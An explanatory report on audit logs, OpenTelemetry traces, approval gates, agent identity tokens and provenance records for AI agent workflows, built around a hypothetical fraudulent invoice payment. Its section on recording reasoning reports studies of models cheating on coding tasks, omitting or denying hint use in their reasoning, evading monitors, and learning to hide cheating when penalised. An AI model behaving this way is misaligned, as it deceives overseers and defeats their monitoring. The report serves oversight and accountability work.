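# Logging, approval gates and provenance records for AI agent workflows: how standards could work and whether to mandate them

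## Agent workflows and the records they leave

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model pursues a goal by choosing actions and carrying them out through software tools. A chatbot's user has to decide what to do with its answer, whereas an agent can itself change a customer record, send an e-mail or make a payment. Organisations already use agents for ordinary work of this kind. Khaleej Times' *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reported a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of respondents from the financial sector had adopted agents in some form, though more than half of those (29% of all respondents) were still running pilots.

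An agent workflow is a task that one or more agents carry out in several steps, with or without people taking part. Most steps happen inside software, seconds apart, and nobody watches them. Anyone who later needs to know what an agent did, and on whose authority, therefore depends on the records the software made at the time. Some organisations also make the workflow stop at certain points until a person approves the next action. Both practices have precedents in bookkeeping and IT security, but they are harder to apply to agents because agents choose their own steps, which a designer cannot fully list in advance.

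### How a workflow runs

A workflow starts with an instruction, which a person types or another program sends on a schedule. The software around the model adds the organisation's standing instructions, the conversation so far, and perhaps some documents from a search. The model reads all this and produces either an answer or a tool call, which is a request to outside software to read or change something. To make the call, the model writes out the name of the tool and the details (an account number, a file path). The surrounding software then executes the request, in many systems after a permission check, and returns the result to the model. The model then produces another step, and the loop continues until the task is finished or something stops it.

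An agent may also hand part of the task to another agent, called a sub-agent. This is delegation if the agent also passes on limited authority, such as permission to read a mailbox. A person can delegate to an agent in the same way. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a typical chain in which a person delegates to a planning agent, which delegates to an executing agent, which calls a tool that calls yet another agent. Tallam adds that ordinary access-control software tends to keep track of only the most recent caller.

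Software can make a record at every one of these points. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists the fields worth capturing across a run, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) does the same for hand-overs between agents, and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) adds the prompts and retrieved documents behind a decision. Sorted by the point in the run, they come to roughly this:

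| Point in the run | What happens | What a record can hold |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | A person or program sets the task | The wording of the task and the purpose that a person approved |
| Model decision | The model picks the next step | The prompt, the documents and earlier results available to the model, the step it chose |
| Permission check | Software tests the step against the organisation's rules | The authority behind the request and its expiry, the rule that applied, the verdict, the approval status |
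| Tool call | Outside software reads or changes something | The tool and the details of the request, minus sensitive fields |
| Result | The tool returns data or an error | The data that entered later decisions |
| Hand-over | One agent passes work to another | The identity of both agents, the task, the authorisation, the time and the outcome |

Proposals differ on how much of a model's decision to record. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (2026), a catalogue of design patterns for agent software, calls for recording the reason an agent acted as well as the action, including the chain of reasoning. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) set a narrower target of actions to which a policy might apply, such as tool calls, file operations, approvals and delegations. They see no need to capture every internal state of the model. The narrower target looks more workable as evidence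 because it covers events that either happened or did not. A system can also store the reasons a model writes down, but those are themselves model output and may not match whatever actually produced the choice.

Even for tool calls, a record that lacks detail is of little use. Nian and colleagues describe a log that shows a database query took place but omits the query's details and the data it returned, so an auditor cannot reconstruct the action.

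### Logs, traces, provenance records and audit records

Telemetry is data that a running system sends out automatically so that others can watch it. It includes measurements, such as the share of requests that fail, and log entries. A log is a stored series of time-stamped entries about events in a system, and almost all software keeps one. But a log entry need not belong to any particular request and usually omits which part of the program produced it, according to OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, an introduction from a project that supplies tools for producing telemetry. If an agent handles forty tasks at once, their entries can end up mixed in one file.

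A trace deals with that problem by linking the records of the steps in one run. Each step's record, called a span, gives its start, end and parent step, so a reader can see that a database query belonged to a particular sub-agent's task, and that the task belonged to a particular request.

A trace usually doesn't show how one step depended on another. Suppose an agent reads three documents and then writes a customer a letter that includes a figure. The trace shows the four steps in order, but not which document supplied the figure. A provenance record shows which people, agents, instructions and data led to an action or output. The idea is older than today's agents. *PROV-DM*, a data model from W3C, the body that maintains the web's technical standards, defines provenance in much the same way, as information about the people, activities and things involved in producing something.

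Engineers can try to work out the dependencies after a run. *AgentTrails* (2026) presents software that rebuilds a dependency graph from chronological logs of tool calls, and the graph showed structure that was not visible in the raw sequence. But the paper acknowledges that there is no benchmark of correct answers to check the graph against. A provenance record rebuilt this way is therefore an inference, and is weaker evidence than one made during the run.

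An audit record is a log entry that someone makes and keeps as evidence for a person who was not there, such as an auditor or a court. Usage is loose, however. The security glossary from NIST, the US standards agency, defines an *audit log* both as "a chronological record of system activities", which describes almost any log, and as a record that provides documentary evidence of specific events. Its definition of an *audit trail* is stricter, because the record must allow someone to reconstruct and examine the events that led to an operation, from its beginning to its result.

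Tallam distinguishes logging from audit more sharply. In Tallam's account, logging is for a developer who reads the entries during an incident. The programmer decides what to log and where, the entries may be free text, and nothing guarantees that they are complete. An auditor, regulator or investigator uses audit to establish what the system did and under whose authority, perhaps long afterwards and with only part of the data.

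Four requirements follow from this difference in readers. Every audit record must have the same fields, so that people can search and compare them. The system must produce one record for each decision, and every component that enforces the decision must add whether it did so. The record must be tamper-evident, so that a checker can detect any later change. An investigator who holds only some of the records must still be able to put limits on what the system may have done. Tallam complains that companies currently take an ordinary log stream, tag it for compliance and treat the result as an audit record.

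This is a designer's standard, and it is demanding. NIST's definition of an audit trail mentions neither tamper-evidence nor fixed fields, so a record could satisfy it and still fall well short of Tallam's standard. Tallam's records are also complete only for actions that pass through the component that makes the decisions. If an agent reaches a payment system by another route, it leaves no record in that component. Still, the distinction seems right, because an entry's purpose determines what it must contain.

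When an agent sends an e-mail, four kinds of record can describe the event. A developer's log might hold the time, the mail server's reply and how long the call took. A trace shows which task led to the call. A provenance record links the text of the e-mail to the customer file that supplied it. An audit record shows who authorised the agent to send the e-mail, which rule applied and whether anyone approved it, in a form that an outsider can check. One stored entry can serve as several of these records if it has the right fields.

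### What the records are for

Organisations use these records to debug, detect problems as they happen, reconstruct events, assign responsibility and prove compliance. Debugging requires a lot of technical detail, but the records seldom need to be kept for long, and developers can tolerate gaps because they can often run the task again. For detection, live telemetry matters more than archived records, because a warning about a runaway agent has little value the next morning.

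The remaining uses of records involve reviewing past events, and gaps in the records do more damage to these uses. Nian and colleagues consider an agent that reads customer records, queries an outside service and sends an e-mail on an employee's behalf. The next day, the recipient reports that the e-mail disclosed information it should not have.

Reconstruction means establishing what the agent did and in what circumstances. For example, a policy check may have blocked the first version of an e-mail, after which the agent changed the content and a person approved the second version. If the record contains only the e-mail that went out, an auditor cannot tell whether the first version passed the check or the agent got round the rules on a retry. According to Nian and colleagues, current tools often omit retries, approvals and hand-overs or record them poorly.

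Responsibility may lie with the employee, the deployer (the organisation that uses the AI system), the provider (the company that supplies it) or whoever made one of the tools. If a log names only the last agent to act, investigators cannot use it to trace responsibility beyond that agent. Someone checking compliance with a rule such as "this tool requires prior approval" may find that the agent followed it, that the agent broke it, or that nobody can tell. If the record has no field for approvals, only the third finding is possible, however many events the record contains. All of these findings assume that nobody has altered the evidence.

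Nian and colleagues define accountability as the ability to determine compliance and assign responsibility, auditability as the system property that makes this possible, and auditing as the work of doing it. Their central claim is that no agent system can be accountable without auditability, which is nearly true by definition given how they use the terms. The claim is too strong in a wider sense of accountability, since a court may be able to hold a company liable for damage its agent caused without knowing which component went wrong. The company would then lack the means to show that it followed its own rules or to pass the cost on to a supplier.

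### Approval gates and levels of human involvement

An approval gate is a point that a workflow cannot pass until an authorised person has approved a specific action, whereas records mostly help after the action. Sending a manager a weekly summary does not count as a gate, and neither does a committee's decision to deploy the agent. The Financial Stability Board, a global standard-setter for finance, proposed gates in non-binding draft guidance in June 2026. Khaleej Times reported that the draft's examples of actions that should need human approval included financial transactions above certain thresholds. In the final version, which CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* covered in October, the board tells firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval.

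Gates are one arrangement among several. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members supervise securities markets, published a toolkit for supervising AI on 25 May 2026. It is non-binding and, as Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026) notes, it covers everything from older machine learning to agents. A law-firm bulletin on Mondaq gives its four levels of human involvement:

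- Human in control: the system cannot act on its own output, and a person uses the output or ignores it.
- Human in the loop: the system acts on a particular output only if a person approves.
- Human on the loop: the system acts on a particular output unless a person disapproves.
- Human out of the loop: the system acts without human involvement.

The two middle levels differ in whether an action goes ahead when the person does nothing. It does if the person is on the loop, but not if they are in the loop. An approval gate puts a person in the loop for the action it guards.

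IOSCO's middle levels refer to a particular recommendation or output, and it makes sense to apply all four levels to each step of a workflow separately. One workflow can then contain several levels. For example, an agent might search files with nobody involved but need approval before it deletes one. If a company calls the whole workflow "human in the loop" because of that approval gate, the label is accurate only for the deletion step.

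Higher-autonomy organisational AI means agents that carry out an organisation's work over many steps with few human decisions in between. In IOSCO's terms, people are on the loop or out of the loop for most of the steps. A workflow with a few approval gates still counts. A program that drafts replies for staff to send does not, because a person is in control. Nor does a coding agent that asks before every command, as long as someone really answers each time. The boundary is a matter of degree, and rules that attached legal duties to it would have to define it more exactly.

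A technical standard is a published specification, usually written by experts in a standards body, that organisations may choose to follow. A law binds everyone within its scope, and courts or regulators can penalise those who break it. Some laws, such as the EU's AI Act, refer to standards for the detail, and following the standard is then one way to show compliance with the law.

### An invoice for 48,000 euros

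In a hypothetical case, a company's agent must pay an invoice for 48,000 euros. A sub-agent reads new bank details in an e-mail attachment. A finance manager must approve any payment above 10,000 euros, and a payment tool makes the payment.

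## Turning an agent run into a log

Software can record most of the invoice run automatically. Developers add instrumentation, which is code that creates a span each time the agent calls a model or a tool. People outside the team can read these spans only if the fields have agreed names. OpenTelemetry publishes such names for generative AI as "semantic conventions". According to Greptime (2026), a database vendor, OpenTelemetry set up a group to work on these conventions in April 2024. The group began with model calls and later took on agents, tool calls and content capture.

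### From a running agent to stored spans

When a run starts, the instrumentation generates a random identifier for the whole trace and opens the first span. Each later step gets its own span, which carries the trace identifier and the identifier of its parent, normally the span that was open when the step began. If a step runs on another machine, the calling program has to send both identifiers with its request. If even one service fails to pass them on, the run splits into two traces that look unrelated.

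While a span is open, the instrumentation attaches attributes, which are named fields such as the model or the tool. When the step ends, the instrumentation records the end time and adds the span to a queue in memory. A background process sends the queued spans in batches to a collector, a program that can filter or redact them before forwarding them to a database. A crash destroys any spans still in the queue, and if the queue fills up, the software normally drops new spans to avoid slowing down the agent. These losses will hardly affect an engineer's study of average response times, but they might include the record of a payment that an auditor is looking for.

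A span can also cover more than one attempt. *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry* (Holloran, 2026) says a model call's span should include automatic retries, because otherwise a failed call followed by a successful one looks like one fast call. Including retries makes the timings accurate, but an investigator who wants to examine each attempt needs more detailed records beneath the span.

### Required and optional attributes

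The conventions label each attribute as required, conditionally required (usually if the information is available), recommended, or opt-in, meaning the software records it only if the operator asks. The table draws on OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*. Every type of span must also carry an error type if the step failed.

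| Span | What it covers | Always required | Required if available or applicable | Opt-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create agent | Setting up an agent, usually on a remote service | Operation name, model provider | Agent's name, ID, version and description; model | Standing instructions |
| Invoke workflow | A process that groups several agents or other AI operations | Operation name | Workflow name | Input and output messages |
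| Invoke agent (remote) | One run of an agent on a remote service | Operation name, model provider | Agent's name, ID and version; conversation ID; data source | Messages, standing instructions, tool definitions |
| Model call | One request to a model | Operation name, model provider | Model, conversation ID | Messages, standing instructions, tool definitions |
| Execute tool | One use of a tool | Operation name | – | Arguments and result |

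The last row matters most for evidence, since agents affect the world through tools. The only attribute a successful tool span must have is the operation name, "execute_tool". The tool's name and the call's identifier are recommended. The arguments, such as the amount and account number of a payment, are opt-in. A payment record can therefore follow the conventions and omit the amount and account number.

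Some tool calls may produce no span, because tools often run inside a company's own application code, where ready-made instrumentation may not reach them. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add the missing spans by hand, and anyone who relies on the log has to know whether the developers did so.

The tree also depends on the framework. OpenTelemetry says instrumentation should emit a workflow span only if it can reliably distinguish a workflow from a single agent. It gives the example of CrewAI, which should produce a workflow span because it has a separate concept of a "crew" of agents. The ADK framework should not, because it treats the coordinator as just another agent. The same business process can therefore produce different trees in two systems that both follow the rules. An earlier version of OpenTelemetry's page had no workflow span.

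Monitoring companies then make their own adjustments. Honeycomb requires a conversation ID and an agent name on agent spans, whereas the conventions require them only where available. The example trace in Sentry's *AI Agent Observability* labels model calls "gen_ai.request", which isn't one of the operation names that OpenTelemetry lists. A search for the official name could therefore return nothing, with no error message. Attributes with the same name can also hold different measurements. Holloran points out that OpenAI's count of input tokens (the units of text that models process) includes cached text, while Anthropic's excludes it. If a developer copies both figures into the same attribute, the counts won't be comparable.

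### Why prompts and outputs stay out by default

OpenTelemetry tells instrumentation developers not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the operator opts in. This content is often large and sensitive, so it can be expensive to store and subject to regulation. A company may also want to give some people access to operational data and others access to customer data.

An operator who wants to record the content can put it on the spans, or store it elsewhere and put only a reference on the span. OpenTelemetry considers the first option best suited to settings such as testing, and recommends separate storage for production systems that handle large volumes or sensitive data. Separate storage also seems better for audit records, because a company can keep the full text for a few investigators while its engineers keep using the traces. However, OpenTelemetry has not yet documented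 a common way to write the references, so an outside auditor would need the company's help to follow them.

Even with capture switched on, the stored text may differ from what the model read. Instrumentation may truncate long messages, and the operator can install a hook (custom code) that changes messages before the software records them. Using a hook to remove customers' names is sensible, but the record should include a note of the removal.

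Sources give different names for the setting that turns on content capture. Holloran gives one ending in CAPTURE_CONTENT, while TinyFish, an AI company, gives one ending in CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT. An operator who sets the wrong one for their software may collect no content and find out only after an incident.

### What sampling does to evidence

Busy systems produce more traces than most companies want to pay for, so operators often keep only a sample. A sample works well for measuring performance, since a random tenth of the traces gives a good estimate of the average response time, but it works badly for reconstructing a particular event because the operator may not have kept that event's trace.

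Suppose a company keeps a random 10% of its traces and an agent makes 20 fraudulent payments, each in a separate run. On average, the company will have traces of two of the payments, and there is about a 12% chance (0.9^20) that it will have none. An auditor who finds no trace of a payment also can't tell whether the agent never made it or the sampler discarded the trace.

Sampling by importance is harder for agents than for ordinary software. Software often decides whether to keep a trace when the run begins, and all later spans follow that decision. But an agent chooses its steps as it goes, so nobody knows at the start whether the run will include a payment. Deciding separately for each span wouldn't necessarily help. OpenTelemetry lists the attributes that should be present when a span starts so that a sampler can use them, and for a tool span the only one is the operation name, so the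 sampler may not know which tool is about to run.

Alternatively, an operator can wait until the run is over to decide whether to keep its trace. It could then keep every trace in which the payment tool ran, if the instrumentation recorded the tool's name. A rule that keeps only slow or failed runs could miss a payment to a fraudster's account, because such a payment can be fast and free of errors.

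A simpler solution is to sample the telemetry and write audit records separately, without sampling. The conventions partly allow for this, since instrumentation that supports a hook for uploading content should run it whether or not the sampler keeps the span. The uploaded messages include the model's request to a tool and, at the next model call, the tool's reply. But supporting the hook is optional, and it would miss a tool that runs with no model call before or after it.

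### The invoice run as a trace

With the default settings and no sampling, the invoice run from the previous section might leave the following spans. The names and times are invented. All eight spans share one trace identifier. The table omits four other model calls.

| Span | Parent | Name | Start | End | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | invoke_workflow invoice_payment | 09:14:02 | 09:47:35 | Workflow name |
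| B | A | invoke_agent payments_agent | 09:14:02 | 09:47:35 | Provider, agent name, version |
| C | B | invoke_agent invoice_reader | 09:14:05 | 09:14:14 | Provider, agent name, version |
| D | C | execute_tool read_attachment | 09:14:07 | 09:14:08 | Tool name, call ID |
| E | C | chat model-x | 09:14:08 | 09:14:14 | Provider, model, token counts |
| F | B | execute_tool request_approval | 09:14:17 | 09:47:22 | Tool name, call ID |
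| G | B | chat model-x | 09:47:22 | 09:47:27 | Provider, model, token counts |
| H | B | execute_tool send_payment | 09:47:27 | 09:47:29 | Tool name, call ID |

This already shows that a sub-agent read an attachment before the payment, that the agent called the approval tool, and that the payment tool returned after two seconds without an error. An engineer could see at once that nearly all of the delay was in span F.

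The log does not show who approved the payment. The 33 minutes in span F suggest that a person was involved, but a timed-out request or a script that approves everything after half an hour could leave the same span. If the operator had captured tool results, the reply might contain the finance manager's name, but only if the approval tool's developer happened to include it.

It also doesn't show what the manager approved. The manager could have approved 48,000 euros to the supplier's old account, and the agent could then have sent the money to the new one. An investigator would need the captured arguments to compare the request in F with the payment in H. Without them, the two spans show only that an approval request came before a payment.

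The trace also lacks information about authority. It records which agent paid, but not who set the task or what permission let the agent use the company's bank account.

The money may also not have moved. The absence of an error in H means only that the tool finished normally. The bank could have queued the payment or rejected it an hour later without changing the trace. To find out whether the money moved, an investigator needs the bank's transaction reference and its record of the payment.

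If the manager takes until the next day to respond, the program may shut down and resume under a new trace identifier. The conversation ID could still connect the two parts of the run, if the software recorded one.

### Fields for approvals and authority

Newer versions of the conventions seem not to fill these gaps, though doing so would make them more useful as evidence. The workflow span, a later addition, has no attributes for the approver, authority or approval status. TinyFish likewise says that the conventions as a whole have no attribute for a human approval decision and nothing that ties an approval to the action it authorised.

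Kovrr, a software vendor, argues that the project left out verdicts deliberately. To standardise a judgment that an output was false or broke a policy, the project would have to standardise the policy, and policies differ between organisations. This is a good reason to leave out verdicts on quality but not approvals, because whether a named manager approved a payment at 09:47 doesn't depend on anyone's policy.

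A format can record a decision without standardising the rule behind it. In a proposal from Kube Agentic Networking, a group working on Kubernetes (widely used software for running programs across many machines), each permission check would produce a span containing the name of the deciding rule and the action taken, such as "allow" or "deny". The group suggests that OpenTelemetry could adopt these fields. For the invoice, the span might record "deny" for the first attempt and name the rule "payments over 10,000 euros", but it would still not identify the manager.

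A company can add its own attributes for approvals and authority. Its engineers will understand them, but an auditor who works with ten companies may have to learn ten formats.

### The status of the conventions

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* lists the conventions' status as "Development", so attribute names can still change. The conventions have also moved to a separate repository, according to *Moved*, a notice on OpenTelemetry's site. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, dates the move to June 2026, but the new repository already existed in May, when it had 123 open issues.

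Wang found no official release from the new repository as of 21 August, and there is no sign of one since. The OpenTelemetry blog announced other releases that autumn, including version 3.0 of the project's JavaScript toolkit, but none for these conventions. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026), posted on 12 November, describes a trial in which AI agents write new instrumentation to fit the conventions and engineers review the result. Holloran wrote on 4 December that everything in the repository was still in Development, and advised developers to pin the version of the instrumentation they use.

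Old and new attribute names will coexist for some time, because OpenTelemetry tells developers of existing instrumentation to keep producing the older version of its conventions by default and to offer the latest one as an option. A company that keeps records for years should therefore store the convention version with each record. Lawmakers would be unwise to write these attribute names into a rule today. They could require the information itself, such as the approver's identity, and leave the names to a technical standard.

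### Whether to record the model's stated reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they answer or call a tool. The conventions list no separate attribute for this reasoning in a model call, so a company that wants to keep it would probably store it with the output messages. Some providers return only a summary of the reasoning.

The reasoning can save an investigator a lot of time. In the invoice case, the model might write that the attachment gives a new account number and that the supplier's details need updating. The investigator would then know to examine the attachment. Baker and colleagues (2025) tested a similar use in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, where one OpenAI model looked for cheating by another on programming tasks. The monitoring model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions.

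But in experiments, models' reasoning often left out the real cause of their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions, some with a hint to the answer. When the hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. *Reasoning Models Will Blatantly Lie About Their Reasoning* (Walden, 2026) extended the experiment and found that models would deny relying on hints even when asked directly about them.

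Hints in a quiz are an artificial test, and a model barely needs to reason to use one. *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (Emmons et al., 2025) found that models had trouble hiding their intentions when the task was hard enough to require written reasoning. That is somewhat reassuring for long engineering tasks, but less relevant to an invoice, because copying an account number from an attachment is easy.

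It therefore seems right to keep the reasoning for consequential actions when the provider makes it available, but to label it as model output and treat it as a lead to check. Reasoning that never mentions the attachment is only weak evidence that the attachment had no effect. An investigator who suspects the attachment can rerun the step several times with and without it and see whether the payment changes.

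Companies should also be careful about using these logs in training. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing about cheating, it learned to cheat without writing about it. A company that did the same would make its future logs less informative.

### A minimum record for one action

The gaps above suggest that a log should record at least the following for an action with real consequences, such as a payment, a deletion or a message to an outsider. Reading a public web page would justify much less detail. The right-hand column shows how OpenTelemetry's conventions handle each item.

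| Field | Reason for including it | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Trace, span and parent identifiers | Connect the action to its run and to the step that led to it | Always present |
| Start and end times | Put events in order and allow comparison with other systems' records | Always present |
| Serial number | A gap in the numbers reveals a missing record | No field |
| Agent name and version, model | The same instruction can produce different behaviour after an update | Mostly required if available, on agent and model spans |
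| Person or program that set the task, and the permission used | Responsibility can't be traced past the agent without them | No field |
| Tool name and exact arguments | Show what the agent tried to do, including the amount and the payee | Name recommended, arguments opt-in |
| References to the inputs the model had | Let an investigator find a false document or a planted instruction | Content opt-in, no common form of reference |
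| Rule applied and verdict, including refusals | Show whether the agent obeyed the rules and whether it tried again after a refusal | No field, but Kube Agentic Networking proposes one |
| Approver, decision, time and the exact action approved | Allow a comparison between what the person approved and what the agent did | No field |
| Result, with the outside system's reference number | Separates an attempt from a completed action and allows a check with the bank | Error type required on failure, result opt-in |
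| Format version and a note of any redaction | Let a later reader interpret old names and know what is missing | No field for redaction |

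## Tracing an action to its authority and its inputs

Logs could easily include fields for the person who set a task and the permission the agent used. The harder problem is that the payment system often can't tell that a request came from an agent. Companies also usually have the documents an agent read, but they seldom record which ones the agent used for each action.

### Agents that use a person's login

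The quickest way to give an agent access to a company's systems is to hand it an employee's password, key or open session. In its *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), the OpenID Foundation, a non-profit that maintains login standards for online services, called this practice widespread.

When a system receives a request, it checks the credential and logs the credential's account. An agent using a clerk's session therefore leaves the same entry as the clerk clicking a button. An investigator may find clues elsewhere, such as forty actions in two seconds, but the entry doesn't show which of them acted. According to the OpenID Foundation, the same confusion affects security monitoring and compliance reports. Its members described private equity firms whose AI assistants read deal documents with partners' credentials, and insurers whose agents decide claims under human adjusters'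 accounts. These anecdotes don't show how common the practice is, but they come from businesses that must satisfy auditors and regulators.

NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, reported the same pattern after a public consultation. Employees also install agents on their own computers, where an agent may run under the employee's account with all of the employee's permissions. NIST warns that this undermines non-repudiation, the assurance that people cannot credibly deny actions they took or authorised. An employee who stole money could blame the agent, and a company whose agent made an expensive mistake could blame the employee.

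### Separate identities and short-lived tokens

The OpenID Foundation mainly recommends that every agent have its own identity, with credentials that link it both to its software and to the person or organisation it acts for. Systems can do this with tokens, which are short pieces of data that a program presents in place of a password. The server that issues a token can sign it so that others can check where it came from. OAuth, a widely used standard for such tokens, already lets people give an app access to their calendar without revealing their password.

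Suppose that an accounts clerk started the invoice run. With tokens, the payment could work like this:

1. The payments agent proves its identity to the company's authorisation server with a key of its own.
2. The server checks that the clerk may delegate invoice payments. It then issues a token that names the clerk as the person represented and the payments agent as the actor. The token also states what it permits, which system may accept it and when it expires.
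3. The agent sends the token to the payment tool with its request. The tool checks the signature, the expiry time and the limits, and copies both names into its log.

Token Exchange, a 2020 extension to OAuth, defines separate fields for the person and the actor. But it also allows impersonation, in which the token names only the person. A company could adopt modern tokens throughout and still get logs that don't distinguish the clerk from the agent, so a standard for agent records would have to require both names.

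The OpenID Foundation wants tokens for most agent operations to expire within minutes, though its members have seen production systems with tokens that last four months. NIST points out that ordinary tokens work for anyone who holds them, so a log entry with the agent's name shows only that someone presented the agent's token. A thief has much less time to misuse a five-minute token, which improves security and makes the log entry better evidence that the agent itself acted. If the server issues a new token for each task, the log also ties the action to that task. A protocol called DPoP adds protection by making the sender prove that it holds a secret key.

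The manager in the invoice run took 33 minutes to respond, so a five-minute token issued at the start of the run would have expired before the payment. The agent would need a new one, and the server could refuse to issue it until it found the manager's approval. This looks like a useful side effect of short token lifetimes, because the company would then have a second record, made by different software, that the approval came before the payment.

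Even a valid token doesn't show that the person wanted this particular payment. The clerk may have authorised the agent to pay invoices in general without ever seeing this one. Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents* reported a conference talk in which Dominic Forrest of iProov, an identity-verification company, raised concerns about agents that can prove a valid login when nobody has verified their specific intent.

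### Chains of delegation

Sub-agents add steps between a person and an action, and software often tracks only the most recent caller. In an example from the OpenID Foundation, the last service in a chain may receive a request that identifies only "Agent D", not the person or the agents in between.

Token Exchange can preserve some of this history. When the payments agent asks the invoice reader to open the attachment, the server can swap the payments agent's token for a narrower one. The new token still names the clerk, and it lists the invoice reader as the current actor and the payments agent as the previous one. It permits only reading attachments, so an attacker who takes over the invoice reader can't use it to make a payment. But the attacker can still have the invoice reader pass false bank details to the payments agent, which does have permission to pay.

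The OpenID Foundation says that existing token formats don't represent such chains cleanly. Under Token Exchange, the receiving system must ignore the list of earlier actors when deciding whether to grant access. The list is also incomplete if any agent passes on its own token instead of exchanging it, because the next agent then doesn't appear. The group that maintains OAuth is developing "transaction tokens" to carry a request's context through a whole series of calls, but few systems had adopted them by March 2026.

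An investigator can learn little from an expired token unless somebody logged what it allowed. The Foundation therefore lists what systems should record each time they issue, exchange or check a token. The right-hand column applies the list to the invoice.

| What to record | Invoice example |
|---|---|
| Authority that issued the token | The company's authorisation server |
| Agent that received it | Payments agent |
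| Person or agent at the start of the chain | Accounts clerk |
| What the token permits and where | One payment of up to 50,000 euros, through the payment tool only |
| Period of validity | 09:47:22 to 09:52:22 |
| Any reduction in authority on exchange | None for the payment (the invoice reader's token allowed reading only) |
| Final decision by the receiving system | Payment tool accepted the request |

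Some questions about identity have no agreed answer yet, such as whose permissions should apply when an agent serves a chat channel whose members have different permissions, and whether an agent keeps its identity after an update. The OpenID Foundation argues that an agent's identity should cover its configuration as well as its software, because two agents that share a model but have different standing instructions can behave differently.

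*Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) shows formally that a record system can apply an unstated rule about which records refer to the same thing, even when every individual record is correct. The paper is about record systems in general, but the same problem can arise in agent logs. If a company keeps one identifier for its payments agent through a year of changed instructions, its records will attribute the behaviour of several configurations to one agent. Storing a version number for the instructions with each action would largely solve this.

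### NIST's questions and design tenets

The National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example security systems from commercial products, took up these problems in February 2026. Its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), asked the public two questions about auditing and non-repudiation: how to ensure that agents log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable way, and how to ensure non-repudiation for an agent's actions and tie them back to a human authorisation.

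Logging intent is the harder part of the first question, because an agent's stated intent, like its stated reasoning, is only a starting point for investigation. The second question is easier if it means tying an action to the person who delegated the task, because tokens can do that. Tying the action to a person who approved that exact action requires a separate record of what the person saw and accepted.

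Booth and colleagues also asked how to handle delegation and how to bind an agent's identity to a human's when a person has to authorise a step. Their proposed project would track where prompts and input data came from, so that a system could consider their source before allowing an action. They left agents from untrusted outside sources, one of the hardest cases, until after the first phase.

The paper drew more than 600 responses, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST followed it on 27 October with ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026). As Biometric Update summarises them, the tenets include these points about records and human approval:

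- Every agent has an accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for and traceable to whoever launched it.
- People become involved when the stakes rise.
- The system keeps what an agent is allowed to do separate from what it decides to try.
- A tamper-evident trail, which the agent cannot alter, records its actions.

The third point matters for records because, if the agent's software makes the request and separate software decides whether to allow it, a log can contain both the request and the decision. The first point is incomplete in the invoice case, because tracing the agent to whoever launched it leads to the clerk, not the manager who approved the payment.

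The tenets are guidance from a blog post and bind nobody. NIST acknowledges that today's standards and technology don't fully meet all of them. It plans to test them in demonstrations and then publish a practice guide with example systems and build details. The NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, invites comments on a rolling basis. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term for AI that federal agencies now have to use.)

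### Joining up the inputs

In the invoice case, even a perfect record of authority could fail to reveal a fraud. The clerk started the run, the manager approved a payment and the agent had permission to pay. If the new account number belongs to a fraudster, the investigator has to find out where the number came from.

The company may already hold all the necessary data. Its mail server has the attachment, the agent's software has the prompts, the approval system has the manager's response and the payment tool has the account number. Even if each log is accurate, the investigator may be unable to link their entries, because the mail server identifies an e-mail by a message number while the payment tool records only a payment reference. Matching entries by time or amount works for a single invoice but becomes guesswork when the agent handles dozens at once, some for the same sum.

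W3C's PROV model, a web standard since 2013, offers a common way to write down the missing links. It has three basic types of item. An entity is a thing, such as a document, a prompt or a payment order. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent, in PROV's sense, is whoever or whatever bears some responsibility for an activity or entity, so the finance manager and the company are agents as much as the AI system is. PROV then defines relations between these items, and the following matter most here:

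| Relation | Meaning | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Used | An activity took an entity as input | A model call used the text of the attachment |
| Was generated by | An activity produced an entity | The model call generated a summary |
| Was derived from | One entity came from another, for example by copying or revision | The account number in the payment order came from the attachment |
| Was associated with | An agent had responsibility for an activity | The payments agent ran the payment tool |
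| Was attributed to | An entity is credited to an agent | The approval came from the finance manager |
| Acted on behalf of | One agent had authority from another | The payments agent acted for the clerk |

The last relation lets one graph record both authority and inputs. But PROV has no built-in terms for a prompt or a model call, so two companies could describe the same agent run in incompatible ways.

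Souza and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *PROV-AGENT*, which adds types to the standard. An AI agent becomes a type of PROV agent, tool runs and model calls become types of activity, and prompts, responses and the model itself become types of entity. The graph links a tool run to the model call that informed it, and that call to its prompt and response. The response can appear as an input to later steps, including ordinary software without AI. This matters because a mistake in one agent's output can spread through everything downstream.

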